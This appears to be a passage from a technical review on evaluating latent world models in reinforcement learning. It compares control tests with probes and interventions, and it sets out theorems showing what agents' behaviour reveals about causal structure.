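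Attributing the failure to the latent itself requires a stricter comparison. The same planners and learning algorithms must succeed when given the true state. Otherwise, the test is too hard for them whatever the latent contains. The five-step planner used by Alrasheed and colleagues doesn't meet this requirement for distant targets. Several different methods must also fail with the latent, including at least one that doesn't use latent distance or imagined rollouts. A model-free learner that acts on encoded latents would be a good choice because neither bad dynamics nor a misleading distance could explain its failure.

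A failed control test does not prove that the latent lacks information. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled CartPole's state variables with a reversible transformation, LeWorldModel failed even though the transformation had removed no information. A latent can be too hard for current methods to use, which is still a practical reason to replace it. To show that it lacks information the task needs, researchers would have to find two situations that require different actions but have the same latent. In the corridor, these could be a red and a green episode when the lamp determines where the goal is.

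LeWorldModel's failure on CartPole from images meets only part of this standard, because the test used one planner and one distance measure. Training a model-free policy on LeWorldModel's frozen CartPole latents would test more directly whether they can support a swing-up.

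## Control tests compared with probes and interventions

A latent state can fail a control test even though it contains the information the task needs, and it can pass while holding that information in a form no person can read. Separating four things that could be true of a single quantity, such as the angle of a pole, makes it clearer what each kind of test shows.

| Property | What it means for the pole's angle | Test that bears on it |
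|---|---|---|
| Present | Someone who had only the latent could work out the angle | A flexible probe, such as a neural network |
| Easy to read | One coordinate, or a weighted sum of coordinates, gives the angle | A simple probe |
| Used | Changing the angle stored in the latent changes the model's predictions or the policy's actions | An intervention on the latent |
| Improves action | The policy earns more real return because it uses the angle | A control test run with and without the angle |

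An intervention on the latent means editing it and checking whether predictions or actions change as expected.

Proving that the angle improves a policy's actions would also prove that the latent contains the angle and that the policy uses it, since the policy couldn't benefit from it otherwise. An ordinary control test measures return without isolating the angle's effect, so a pass is evidence that the latent contains something useful but doesn't show what it is.

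Return doesn't show how easy a latent is to read either, since a rotated latent can be unreadable and still support the same return. *DSReg* (2026) shows how much readability depends on the coordinates by comparing a learned representation with a rotated copy, which contains the same information. From 64 recorded transitions, it fits a small linear model that predicts each coordinate's change from the single input most strongly correlated with it. This model did worse than always predicting the average on the original representation, but the same procedure gave a usable five-step model on the rotated copy.

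### What a high probe score can mean

The best-known criticisms of probes come from research on language models, but they apply to any latent representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation keeps all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any function of that input. A high probe score may then reflect what the probe learned rather than how the representation is organised.

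Their remedy is a control task, where "control" means an experimental control rather than choosing actions. They probed ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

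| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network learned arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse the ranking of two layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

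*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to this one. The control task always gives a word the same label, even a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb in real text. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, unlike in the real task. Selectivity measures how easily a probe can memorise words, which is only one way to get a high score for the wrong reason.

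Studies of world models use other baselines. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained a control probe to predict shuffled values of each physical quantity from the true state. Shuffling leaves no pattern that could carry over to new examples, so this baseline measures how accurate a probe would be by guessing. It doesn't show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the probe itself learns.

When a neural-network probe outperforms a linear one, as it does for the block's angle in LeWorldModel's latent, the gap helps to distinguish whether the latent contains the information from how easily it can be read. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) measures this gap for motion by having each probe use the change between successive latents to predict how far things physically moved. By Hewitt and Liang's argument, part of such a gap may also come from the network's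 greater capacity to learn the task.

### Removing information to test whether a model uses it

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is available, not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words, uses a property by removing it from the representation and measuring how much BERT's predictions worsened. The method trains a linear classifier to find the property, deletes the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common label. As a comparison, the study deleted the same number of random directions. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

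| Property | Probe accuracy (always guessing the most common label) | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |

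A probe could easily find where phrases start, but deleting that information from one layer of BERT did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information earlier and no longer need it in the layer they edited. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase result refutes the assumption that a model uses whatever a probe can read.

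The last row shows why the random comparison matters. Removing grammatical relations meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and deleting that many at random was nearly as destructive. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three properties, and for two of them random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion. They then tried a more precise method that deletes one direction per label, or 41 for grammatical relations. Accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after deleting 41 random directions. BERT does use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by about 15 points rather than 87. The researchers lacked the data to repeat the phrase experiment.

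A good edit must change its target fully and leave everything else alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores these two requirements as completeness $C$ and selectivity $S$ (a different measure from Hewitt and Liang's), each between 0 and 1, and combines them as

$$R=\frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

Suppose an edit completely erases the pole's angle but also destroys most of the latent's information about the cart, giving completeness $C=1$ and selectivity $S=0.2$. Its reliability is 0.33. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero.

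### Equal probe scores and unequal success

Kim holds that whether a world model helps an agent act is a stronger test of the model than probing. The best evidence for this view is in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026). Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained five versions of LeWorldModel on Push-T, each for one pass through the data. Some versions had extra outputs during training. One output predicted the action that links two successive latents, and another predicted the demonstrator's next action from the current latent and the goal latent. A version with four outputs also predicted stand-ins for reward and value. They discarded these outputs before testing, and all five versions used LeWorldModel's usual planner.

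Wang and colleagues then fitted linear probes to predict the simulator's state, the action between two latents, and the action towards a goal. The table gives each probe's $R^2$, the share of variation it explains. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means the probe predicts worse than always guessing the average.

| Version | State | Action | Action towards goal | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
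| Standard | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 49.3% |
| With the action output | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 64.0% |
| With all four outputs | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 71.3% |
| With the action and goal-action outputs | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 92.7% |
| Without the penalty against collapse | −6.14 | 0.14 | −0.67 | 2.0% |

The probes easily detected the collapsed latent in the last row. But among the four working models, each probe's scores differed by at most 0.03, while success rates ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. The state probe scores gave no reason to choose the best of these models over the worst.

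Probes and planners read a latent differently. If training stretches one direction of the latent threefold, a linear probe can give that direction a third of the weight and lose nothing. The planner adds up squared distances as they are, so the stretched direction counts nine times as much. Wang and colleagues express the problem as a bound. Suppose the encoder multiplies true distances by between $\mu$ and $L$, and the predicted final latent is off by at most $\epsilon$. A plan with true cost $c$ then has a latent cost $\hat c$ in the range

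$$\mu c-\epsilon\;\le\;\hat c\;\le\;Lc+\epsilon.$$

With $\mu=1$, $L=3$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, a plan with a true cost of 2 can have a latent cost as high as 6.5. A plan with a true cost of 6 can have a latent cost as low as 5.5, so the planner may choose the worse plan. The bound guarantees the right order only when the worse plan's true cost exceeds 7.

To measure directly how well latent cost ranks plans, they sampled 64 random plans for each of 30 pairs of start and goal, ran each plan in the simulator, and computed the rank correlation between latent cost and true cost. It averaged 0.28 for the standard model and between 0.41 and 0.42 for the other three working models. Better ranking may explain why these three beat the standard model, but not why their own success rates differed so much (64.0%, 71.3% and 92.7%). Among the near-optimal plans that remain at the end of a search, the correlation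 was close to zero for every model. The rank correlation was more informative than the probes, but it couldn't replace running the planner.

Each version was trained only once, so some of the spread could be luck. The models were also far from fully trained. After ten passes through the data, the best version reached 98.7%, only 2.7 points above the published score for LeWorldModel. The experiment is strong evidence that models with equal probe scores can differ greatly in control, but only weak evidence about which training method is best in the long run.

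Maes and colleagues found an independent example in the task of moving between two rooms. LeWorldModel planned less well than a rival called PLDM, even though it matched or beat PLDM on every probe for the agent's position. They concluded that missing information did not cause the weaker planning. This fits the later finding that position made up under 1% of the squared distance to the goal.

### Probing for actions instead of positions

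A probe can also target the action that leads from one latent to the next, which is closer to what a planner needs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ATM*, trained small neural networks to recover this action. They trained separate probes on real transitions, where the encoder produces both latents from observations, and on predicted transitions, where the latent dynamics produce the second latent. They tested each probe on both kinds.

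A probe tested only on predicted transitions can easily score well. The dynamics network receives the action as an input, so it could copy the action into a spare coordinate of its output. The probe would then recover the action perfectly from that coordinate, even though latents encoded from real images contain no such copy.

Chen and colleagues compared many models on a task in which a robot moves a cube. Planning success had a rank correlation of 0.50 with lower prediction loss and 0.81 with lower error from a probe that recovers actions from real transitions. Penalising models whose probe error was different on predicted transitions raised the second correlation only to 0.82.

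They also retrained LeWorldModel with an extra signal that makes actions easier to recover from one kind of transition or the other. The table gives the error of newly trained probes (lower is better) and planning success.

| Task | Extra signal applied to | Error on real transitions | Error on predicted transitions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and cube | Neither | 36.7 | 37 | 74% |
| Robot and cube | Real transitions | 15.9 | 15 | 84% |
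| Robot and cube | Predicted transitions | 33.8 | 11 | 78% |
| Two rooms | Neither | 80.3 | 80 | 87% |
| Two rooms | Real transitions | 79.6 | 79 | 92% |
| Two rooms | Predicted transitions | 79.4 | 8 | 94% |

The cube results support the paper's account. Actions became easiest to recover from predictions in the version trained on predicted transitions, but success rose most in the version trained on real ones. The two-room results fit less well. There, success was highest when a probe could easily recover actions from predictions, even though the same probe failed on real transitions. Error on real transitions barely changed. The study gives no error ranges for these success rates, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

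Chen and colleagues also turned the errors into a score for choosing between models. It picked the better of two cube models in 83% of pairs, and in 99% of pairs whose success rates differed by more than five points. Computing the score takes 3 to 5 seconds per model, while running the planner takes minutes to hours. But one weight in the score comes from success rates already measured on the task. When they applied that weight to pairs from two different model families, accuracy fell to 69%, and refitting the weight raised it to 90%. Researchers must therefore calibrate this probe with control tests before it can replace them. Wang and colleagues' action probe is another reason for caution, since it scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on models whose success rates differed by 43 points.

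### Whether a control test is stronger than a probe

In the strict sense, one test is stronger than another if everything that passes the first also passes the second. Kim's claim is false by this standard, because in the five-cell corridor a constant latent supports the best possible policy, yet no probe can recover the agent's position from it. Passing a probe test doesn't guarantee passing a control test either. A linear probe explained 90% of the variation in the Push-T state from the standard LeWorldModel latent, but the planner still failed half the time.

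Kim's framework requires researchers to evaluate representation quality and planning quality separately. One common mistake it lists is using probe results as evidence about planning. Using planning results as evidence about what a latent contains is the same mistake in reverse.

A narrower version of Kim's claim is sound. Running the agent is the most direct test of whether a latent helps it act, and no probe has matched that test reliably. But a probe is a more direct test of whether the latent contains the pole's angle, because a policy can earn a high return for many reasons unrelated to the angle. Probes can, however, miss faults in the latent dynamics, as when a neural-network probe still decoded the state perfectly while a planner's reward fell.

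Researchers can combine control tests with probes and interventions. For example, they could erase the pole's angle from a latent, let a frozen policy act on the edited latent, and compare its real return with the return after random deletions of the same size. If erasing the angle reduced return more, that would be evidence that the policy uses the angle and benefits from it. Three studies from 2026 examine world models with probes and edits, but none measures real return, so they provide evidence about only the first three properties.

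### Reading and editing Atari world models

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) examined two models of Atari games, DIAMOND and IRIS. Lu and colleagues also tested DIAMOND. IRIS turns each image into 16 discrete codes and predicts later codes with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Zhang fitted linear and neural-network probes to 10,000 frames per game and compared them with probes on raw pixels, on an untrained model and on shuffled labels. The table gives the best $R^2$ for Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks.

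| Probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, neural network | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, neural network | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

In the pixel baseline, a weighted sum of pixels already gives the paddle's position and the score, so the near-perfect figures for those two are no evidence that either model learned anything. The ball's position is also in the pixels, but a linear probe can't extract it from them, so both models have made it easier to read. In IRIS, nearly all of this improvement comes from the encoder. A linear probe on the encoder's output reaches 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer adds only 0.02.

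In Pong, which has a simpler picture, linear probes for the ball reached 0.97 for IRIS and 0.98 for DIAMOND.

To test whether IRIS uses the directions a probe had found for each quantity, Zhang pushed the model's internal state along them and measured how much the predicted codes changed. The size of the push correlated with the size of the change at about 0.97. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions, but did not compare them with random ones, and a larger push in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way. Pushing along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of pushing along the ball's, and without a random baseline it is unclear whether the ball's small effect means anything.

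Two other analyses examine where in the image the information comes from. IRIS's transformer has 40 attention heads, components that each draw on some codes more than others, and the four most selective heads concentrated on different parts of the screen. A head can draw on a code without the result depending on it, so Zhang also replaced one code at a time with zero, an average or a random code. All three replacements gave nearly the same ranking of importance, and the code covering the score and some of the bricks mattered most. This test gives better evidence of what the model uses than the pushes do, because it compares each code with the others. It identifies an important region of the screen, but not what the model represents about it.

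### Edits that must produce the right future

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses a much stricter test. Its world model has a latent of 192 numbers and predicts the motion of two discs that collide in a box. Liu and Chen edit the latent once to represent a change in one disc's velocity, then run the model for 12 steps without new observations. The predicted motion must match what a simulator gives for the changed velocity.

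To find the edit, they ran the model on 1,024 pairs of situations that differ only in one velocity and recorded how the latent differed. They kept the few directions that account for most of these differences. A linear formula, fitted to the same data, turns the current state and the requested change into an edit along those directions. One or two directions were not enough, and four was the smallest number they tested that worked.

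They then froze the procedure and applied it to three newly trained models. The table gives the share of test cases in which the rollout met all the criteria. Passing required at least 80% in both conditions.

| Model | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| First | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| Second | 100.0% | 92.2% |
| Third | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Two of the three models passed, enough to meet the rule Liu and Chen had set in advance. Random edits of the same size passed in none of the three, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or the wrong moment also failed to produce the intended motion. These controls are strong evidence that the models use the edited information when they predict. The formula also worked when Liu and Chen changed both velocity components of a disc at once, although they had fitted it only to single changes. On models trained the same way, about 90% of those rollouts met the criteria.

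When Liu and Chen edited a disc's position by a small amount, the rollouts passed the basic accuracy check in all three development models. But so did rollouts with a random edit or no edit, so the check was evidently too lenient to detect such a small shift. Without these controls, the position edits would have looked as successful as the velocity edits.

A person can request a change in velocity and get the right future without being able to point to where the latent stores velocity. Liu and Chen give the four directions no physical names, and the directions differ from one trained model to the next. After one step, only about 2% to 3% of an edit's effect remains in those directions, and the rest has spread through the latent. The setting was also favorable, because the model received positions and velocities as numbers and its training included examples with edited velocities.

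### An edit that mostly changed its own probe

In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) probed a small version of DreamerV3 for whether the model has recently been predicting badly, which Aadithiyan calls confusion. The probe takes the recurrent state and predicts whether the mismatch between the predicted code and the encoded one is above its median. On a pole swing-up task, a running count of large mismatches, with older ones counting less, explained 80% of the variation in the probe's score, compared with 52% for the current mismatch alone. The latent therefore contains a record of recent errors, although no part of the loss explicitly requires one.

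Aadithiyan then deleted the probe's direction from the latent and compared the effect with that of 50 random directions. The probe's score fell by 0.586, while random deletions changed it by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.026. Half of the effect remained ten steps later. Deleting the probe's direction also affected a rule that requests a real observation whenever the probe's score is high. It changed the rule's decision in 82% of cases, compared with 25% for random directions.

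The comparison with random directions improves on Zhang's edits, which lacked one, but both of these outcomes depend on the probe's own score. Deleting the direction a probe uses is bound to change its output. The persistence over ten steps is more informative because it suggests that the latent dynamics carry the record forward. Two other outcomes, how far imagined rollouts drift from reality and how well the model reconstructs the next observation, don't depend on the probe. Neither changed more than it did after random deletions.

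The effect on the probe's score appeared in all five separately trained models, and the effect on the rule appeared in three. The error in next-step predictions didn't clearly change in any of them. Aadithiyan concludes that the model uses the signal. The study gives good evidence that the signal is present but weak evidence that DreamerV3's predictions depend on this direction, and it didn't test whether the policy depends on it.

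The signal might still be useful. In two of three tasks, with a limited number of real observations, the rule detected more of the large mismatches than a rule based on reconstruction error. However, using the most recent mismatch did about as well or better in two of the three.

### What would justify calling a latent interpretable

Calling a latent state interpretable is a claim about particular quantities, so each one has to be specified and tested. For the pole's angle, a simple probe on the latent state should recover the angle in new recordings more accurately than the same probe applied to raw images or to an untrained encoder's output. The probe should also work on imagined latents, because the policy trains on them. These results would show that a person can read the angle from the latent state.

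To show that the model uses the angle as the probe reads it, researchers would then have to edit the angle in the latent by a stated amount. The model's predictions should change as they would for a real pole tilted by that amount, while the cart's position stays the same. Random edits of equal size and edits to the wrong quantity should not have this effect. Researchers must measure the effect with something other than the probe's score, and the result should hold in several separately trained models. Zhang's probes meet much of the requirement for reading, and Liu and Chen's velocity edits meet much of the requirement for use, but no single model in these studies has met both.

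Success with the angle would make the latent interpretable with respect to the angle. To call the whole latent interpretable, we would need to show that the named quantities account for most of what the model uses, for example by erasing everything else from the latent and finding that predictions remain almost as accurate.

Policy improvement doesn't show whether a latent is readable, because return is as likely to rise with a rotated latent as with a readable one. The exception is a policy that can use only one or two coordinates at a time, as *DSReg*'s small linear model does, since it would need a readable latent to succeed. The policies in Dreamer systems don't have this restriction.

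## What behaviour can reveal about causal structure

Success on a control test can be good evidence that an agent has learned the effects of its own actions, because mistakes about them tend to reduce reward. It is much weaker evidence that the agent's latent state captures which parts of the environment cause changes in which others. For example, an agent can learn which devices a button switches on without learning how those devices affect one another. Theorems published since 2024 prove that behaviour can reveal some of this causal structure, but only when an agent succeeds over a far wider range of goals or conditions than most control tests cover.

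### Predicting a recording and predicting an action

Kim states as a general proposition that a model can predict recorded events well without learning what different actions would lead to. Suppose a recording shows a person pressing a button, and a light comes on after every press. The button is in fact disconnected. A timer turns the light on at 20% of time steps, and the person, who can see the timer, presses only when the light is about to come on. A model that predicts light after every press fits the recording perfectly, but an agent pressing at random moments would see the light come on only 20% of the time. Researchers in causal inference write the two probabilities as

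$$P(\text{light}\mid\text{press})=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{light}\mid do(\text{press}))=0.2.$$

The "do" marks an intervention, which sets the action regardless of whatever would normally lead to it.

An agent that collects its own data can intervene. After it presses at random moments, its data contain many presses with no light, and further training corrects the model. A control test can also expose the mistake, since a policy that learned in the faulty model to press to turn on the light would gain nothing by pressing in the real environment.

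This works only for actions the agent can take and has tried. Dreamer 4's recordings of human play include the players' actions, but a player may act on information the model lacks, like the person who can see the timer. Kim lists several things that could fill the gap, including data labelled with actions, explicit causal assumptions, and a latent divided into objects. Kim also recommends testing a model on substituted actions absent from its training data, rather than on how well it continues a recording.

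### Two lights and one button

Suppose a working button turns two lights on and off together. At least three kinds of wiring would produce this. The table shows what happens under each one when both lights start off.

| Wiring | Press the button | Hold the first light off and press | Hold the second light off and press |
|---|---|---|---|
| The button drives the first light, which drives the second | Both come on | Second stays off | First comes on |
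| The button drives the second light, which drives the first | Both come on | Second comes on | First stays off |
| The button drives each light separately | Both come on | Second comes on | First comes on |

If the agent can only press or wait, every sequence of actions has the same result under all three wirings, so every policy earns the same return under each, whatever the reward. No control test that uses only this button can show which wiring is real, or whether the latent represents it correctly.

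An agent with the wrong causal model can lose reward when one light is held fixed. Suppose someone holds the first light off, each press subtracts 0.1 from the reward, and the agent earns 1 if the second light comes on. If the first light drives the second, pressing yields a reward of −0.1, so the agent should wait. Under either of the other wirings, pressing yields 0.9. Separating those two wirings takes another test, in which someone holds the second light off and the reward depends on the first.

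The ambiguity remains even when the wiring is unreliable. Suppose a press turns on both lights with probability 0.72, only the first with probability 0.08, only the second with probability 0.02, and neither with probability 0.18. The first light might control the second. In that case, the first comes on 80% of the time, and the second comes on 90% of the time when the first is on and 10% when it is off. The same probabilities fit equally well if the second light controls the first. Then the second comes on 74% of the time, and the first comes on 97% of the time when the second is on and 31% when it is off. The two accounts' predictions differ only if someone intervenes. If someone held the first light on, the second would be on 90% of the time if the first controls it, and 74% of the time if it controls the first.

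*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a perfect table of transition probabilities is enough to plan for any goal, but almost any such table is compatible with either causal direction between two variables at the same time step. Shorter time steps can help identify the direction. For example, if one light visibly changes before another, the second can't be causing the change in the first, although a button could still drive both with different delays.

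### Causal structure from coping with changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent's choices reveal causal structure if the agent performs well under enough changes to its environment. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision and receives a payoff that depends on the decision and the environment.

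The changes are local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention alters one variable without regard to the others, for example by holding a light on or switching it to the opposite state. In a mixture, one of several local interventions happens, each with a stated probability. The agent learns which change will occur and must choose well without retraining. Its regret is the difference between the best possible expected payoff and its own.

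A bet on the lights shows how the proof works. Someone presses the button, and the agent earns 1 for correctly predicting whether the second light will be on. Before betting, the agent learns that someone will hold the first light off with probability $q$. If the first light drives the second, the second will be on with probability $1-q$, so the best bet changes from "on" to "off" when $q$ passes 0.5. If the second light drives the first, the second light always comes on and the best bet never changes. A researcher who sees only the agent's bets can therefore tell which light drives the other.

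A researcher can also work out a probability from the point at which the agent changes its bet. Suppose the first light turns on the second only 90% of the time. The agent learns that someone will either hold the first light on, with probability $1-q$, or hold the second light off, with probability $q$. The second light is on with probability $0.9(1-q)$, which equals 0.5 when $q=4/9$. A researcher who sees the bet change there can recover the 90% by calculating $0.5/(1-4/9)=0.9$. The full proof repeats this kind of step, working backwards from the payoff through its causes.

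For an agent with no regret, the theorem recovers the graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the payoff. If the agent has a small regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove conversely that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under such changes.

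The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent must perform well under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, including variables it can't observe. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable affects how much the payoff varies but never its average.

The original theorem also excludes most control tasks, because it requires that the agent's decision not affect the environment variables that affect the payoff. It covers placing a bet, for example, but not pushing the cart in Cart Pole. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, and applies it to tasks with many decisions and hidden states.

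### Transition probabilities from success at many goals

Richens and colleagues studied a different kind of generality, in which the environment stays the same and the goals vary. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

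The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities must not change. The policy must always choose the same action for the same history and goal. Under these conditions the policy determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

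For $P=0.5$, $\delta=0.04$ and $n=101$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.5/96}$, or about 0.07, so the estimate lies between 0.43 and 0.57. The table shows how the bound changes with each quantity.

| True probability | Failure rate | Goal depth | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 101 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 101 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 1,001 | 0.023 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 101 | 0.014 |

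Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent reveals a good deal, if it does so on every goal. In the last row, the possible error is larger than the rare transition's probability, so the agent might know nothing about that transition.

The estimate comes from offering the agent choices. Suppose a button works with an unknown probability, and the agent can satisfy a goal by stepping left first and then having at most $r$ of ten presses work, or by stepping right first and then having more than $r$ work. If the button works 70% of the time, the chance that at most six presses work is 35%, and the chance that at most seven work is 62%. A good agent's first step therefore changes from right to left when $r$ rises from 6 to 7. Only a reliability between about 0.64 and 0.74 would produce a change at that point, so a researcher can estimate the button's reliability from the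 agent's first steps, without watching any presses.

To reach a goal in one step, an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It should prefer a button that works 90% of the time to one that works 60%, and it should make the same choice if the figures are 20% and 10%, so its choice doesn't reveal how often either button works. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect only at one-step goals, its choices place no useful limit on any transition probability.

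Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that every good controller contains a model of what it controls, has the same weakness. Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state, such as "always right" in the five-cell corridor.

They also tested their procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents became competent at deeper goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) later proved a version of the theorem that requires good performance only on average and allows stochastic policies.

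These results recover the effect of each action, $P(\text{next state}\mid \text{state}, do(\text{action}))$. Both papers note that this doesn't determine how variables at the same time step affect each other. An agent can achieve every goal that the button makes possible without knowing how the lights are wired. It would need to know the wiring if it also had to cope with someone holding a light fixed. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

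Nayebi also proves that the effects of actions don't determine what would have happened in a particular case had the agent acted differently. Suppose a light comes on half the time, whether or not the agent presses a button. In one environment, a hidden coin toss decides the outcome and the button does nothing. In another, pressing the button reverses the outcome of the toss. All the transition probabilities are 0.5 in both. But if the agent pressed the button and the light came on, then without the press the light would still have come on in the first environment and would have stayed off in the second.

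### Random policies and hidden states

DreamerV3's policy is partly random and often can't see the full state, so Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions. For goals of depth $2n+1$ and a failure rate below one half, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}}+\frac{2L}{3n}+\frac1n,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

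With the same values as before ($P=0.5$, $\delta=0.04$ and a depth of 101, so $n=50$), this comes to about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for a policy that never randomises. The failure rate has to be below one half because an agent that tossed a coin at every either-or goal would pick the better option half the time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for policies that don't randomise. Each goal offers only two sequences of subgoals, and the error shrinks as $\log n/n$, which is faster than $1/\sqrt n$.

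The result for hidden states is weaker than it first appears. It applies even when every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the hidden states themselves, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell. The goals also have no deadline, so after the first choice the agent can succeed by moving at random. Only the first choice requires knowledge, and Cifuentes warns that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in an environment where everything looks the same could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the hidden states.

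Nayebi's treatment of hidden states is more useful for judging a latent, because it uses bets on future observations and limits which histories an agent's memory can merge. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but a lamp will then turn green with probability 0.8 after the first and 0.2 after the second. An agent with the same latent for both must bet the same way after both. If it bets on green, it does as well as possible after the first history, but after the second it wins 20% of the time when it could have won 80%, a relative loss of 75%. Its average loss over the two histories is 37.5%.

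If such cases make up 10% of the evaluation, the agent's average loss is at least 3.75%. An agent that loses less can't be merging that many pairs of histories. This is a proven version of premise 3 in Kim's argument, since an agent whose latent lacked these distinctions could not have scored so well. However, the theorem requires a known best score for comparison, not just an improvement, and it covers only the distinctions that the bets test.

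Winning bets still doesn't show that the agent knows the odds, because it would bet on green whether the chance of green was 60% or 90%. To find the agent's estimate, Nayebi has it choose between the bet and lotteries with known chances of winning. If the agent prefers the bet to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one, it puts the chance of green between 70% and 80%.

### What the theorems add to a control test

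The theorems support one idea behind control tests, that enough success requires knowledge of the environment. But they assume competence across a wide range of goals, which a rise in one score doesn't show. Recovering all the transition probabilities with Richens and colleagues' method takes about $n$ goals for each combination of state, action and next state. With 20 states, five actions and $n = 100$, that comes to 200,000 goals, far more than the 150 or so separate tasks on which DreamerV3 succeeded.

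The theorems also don't establish where an agent stores its information about the environment. A Dreamer agent's choices depend on both its latent and the weights of its actor network. Because the transition probabilities stay the same from step to step, the actor's weights could hold all of the agent's information about them, and the latent, which changes at every step, could record only the current situation. Such an agent could satisfy the theorems even if its latent dynamics were inaccurate. Richens and colleagues state that their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

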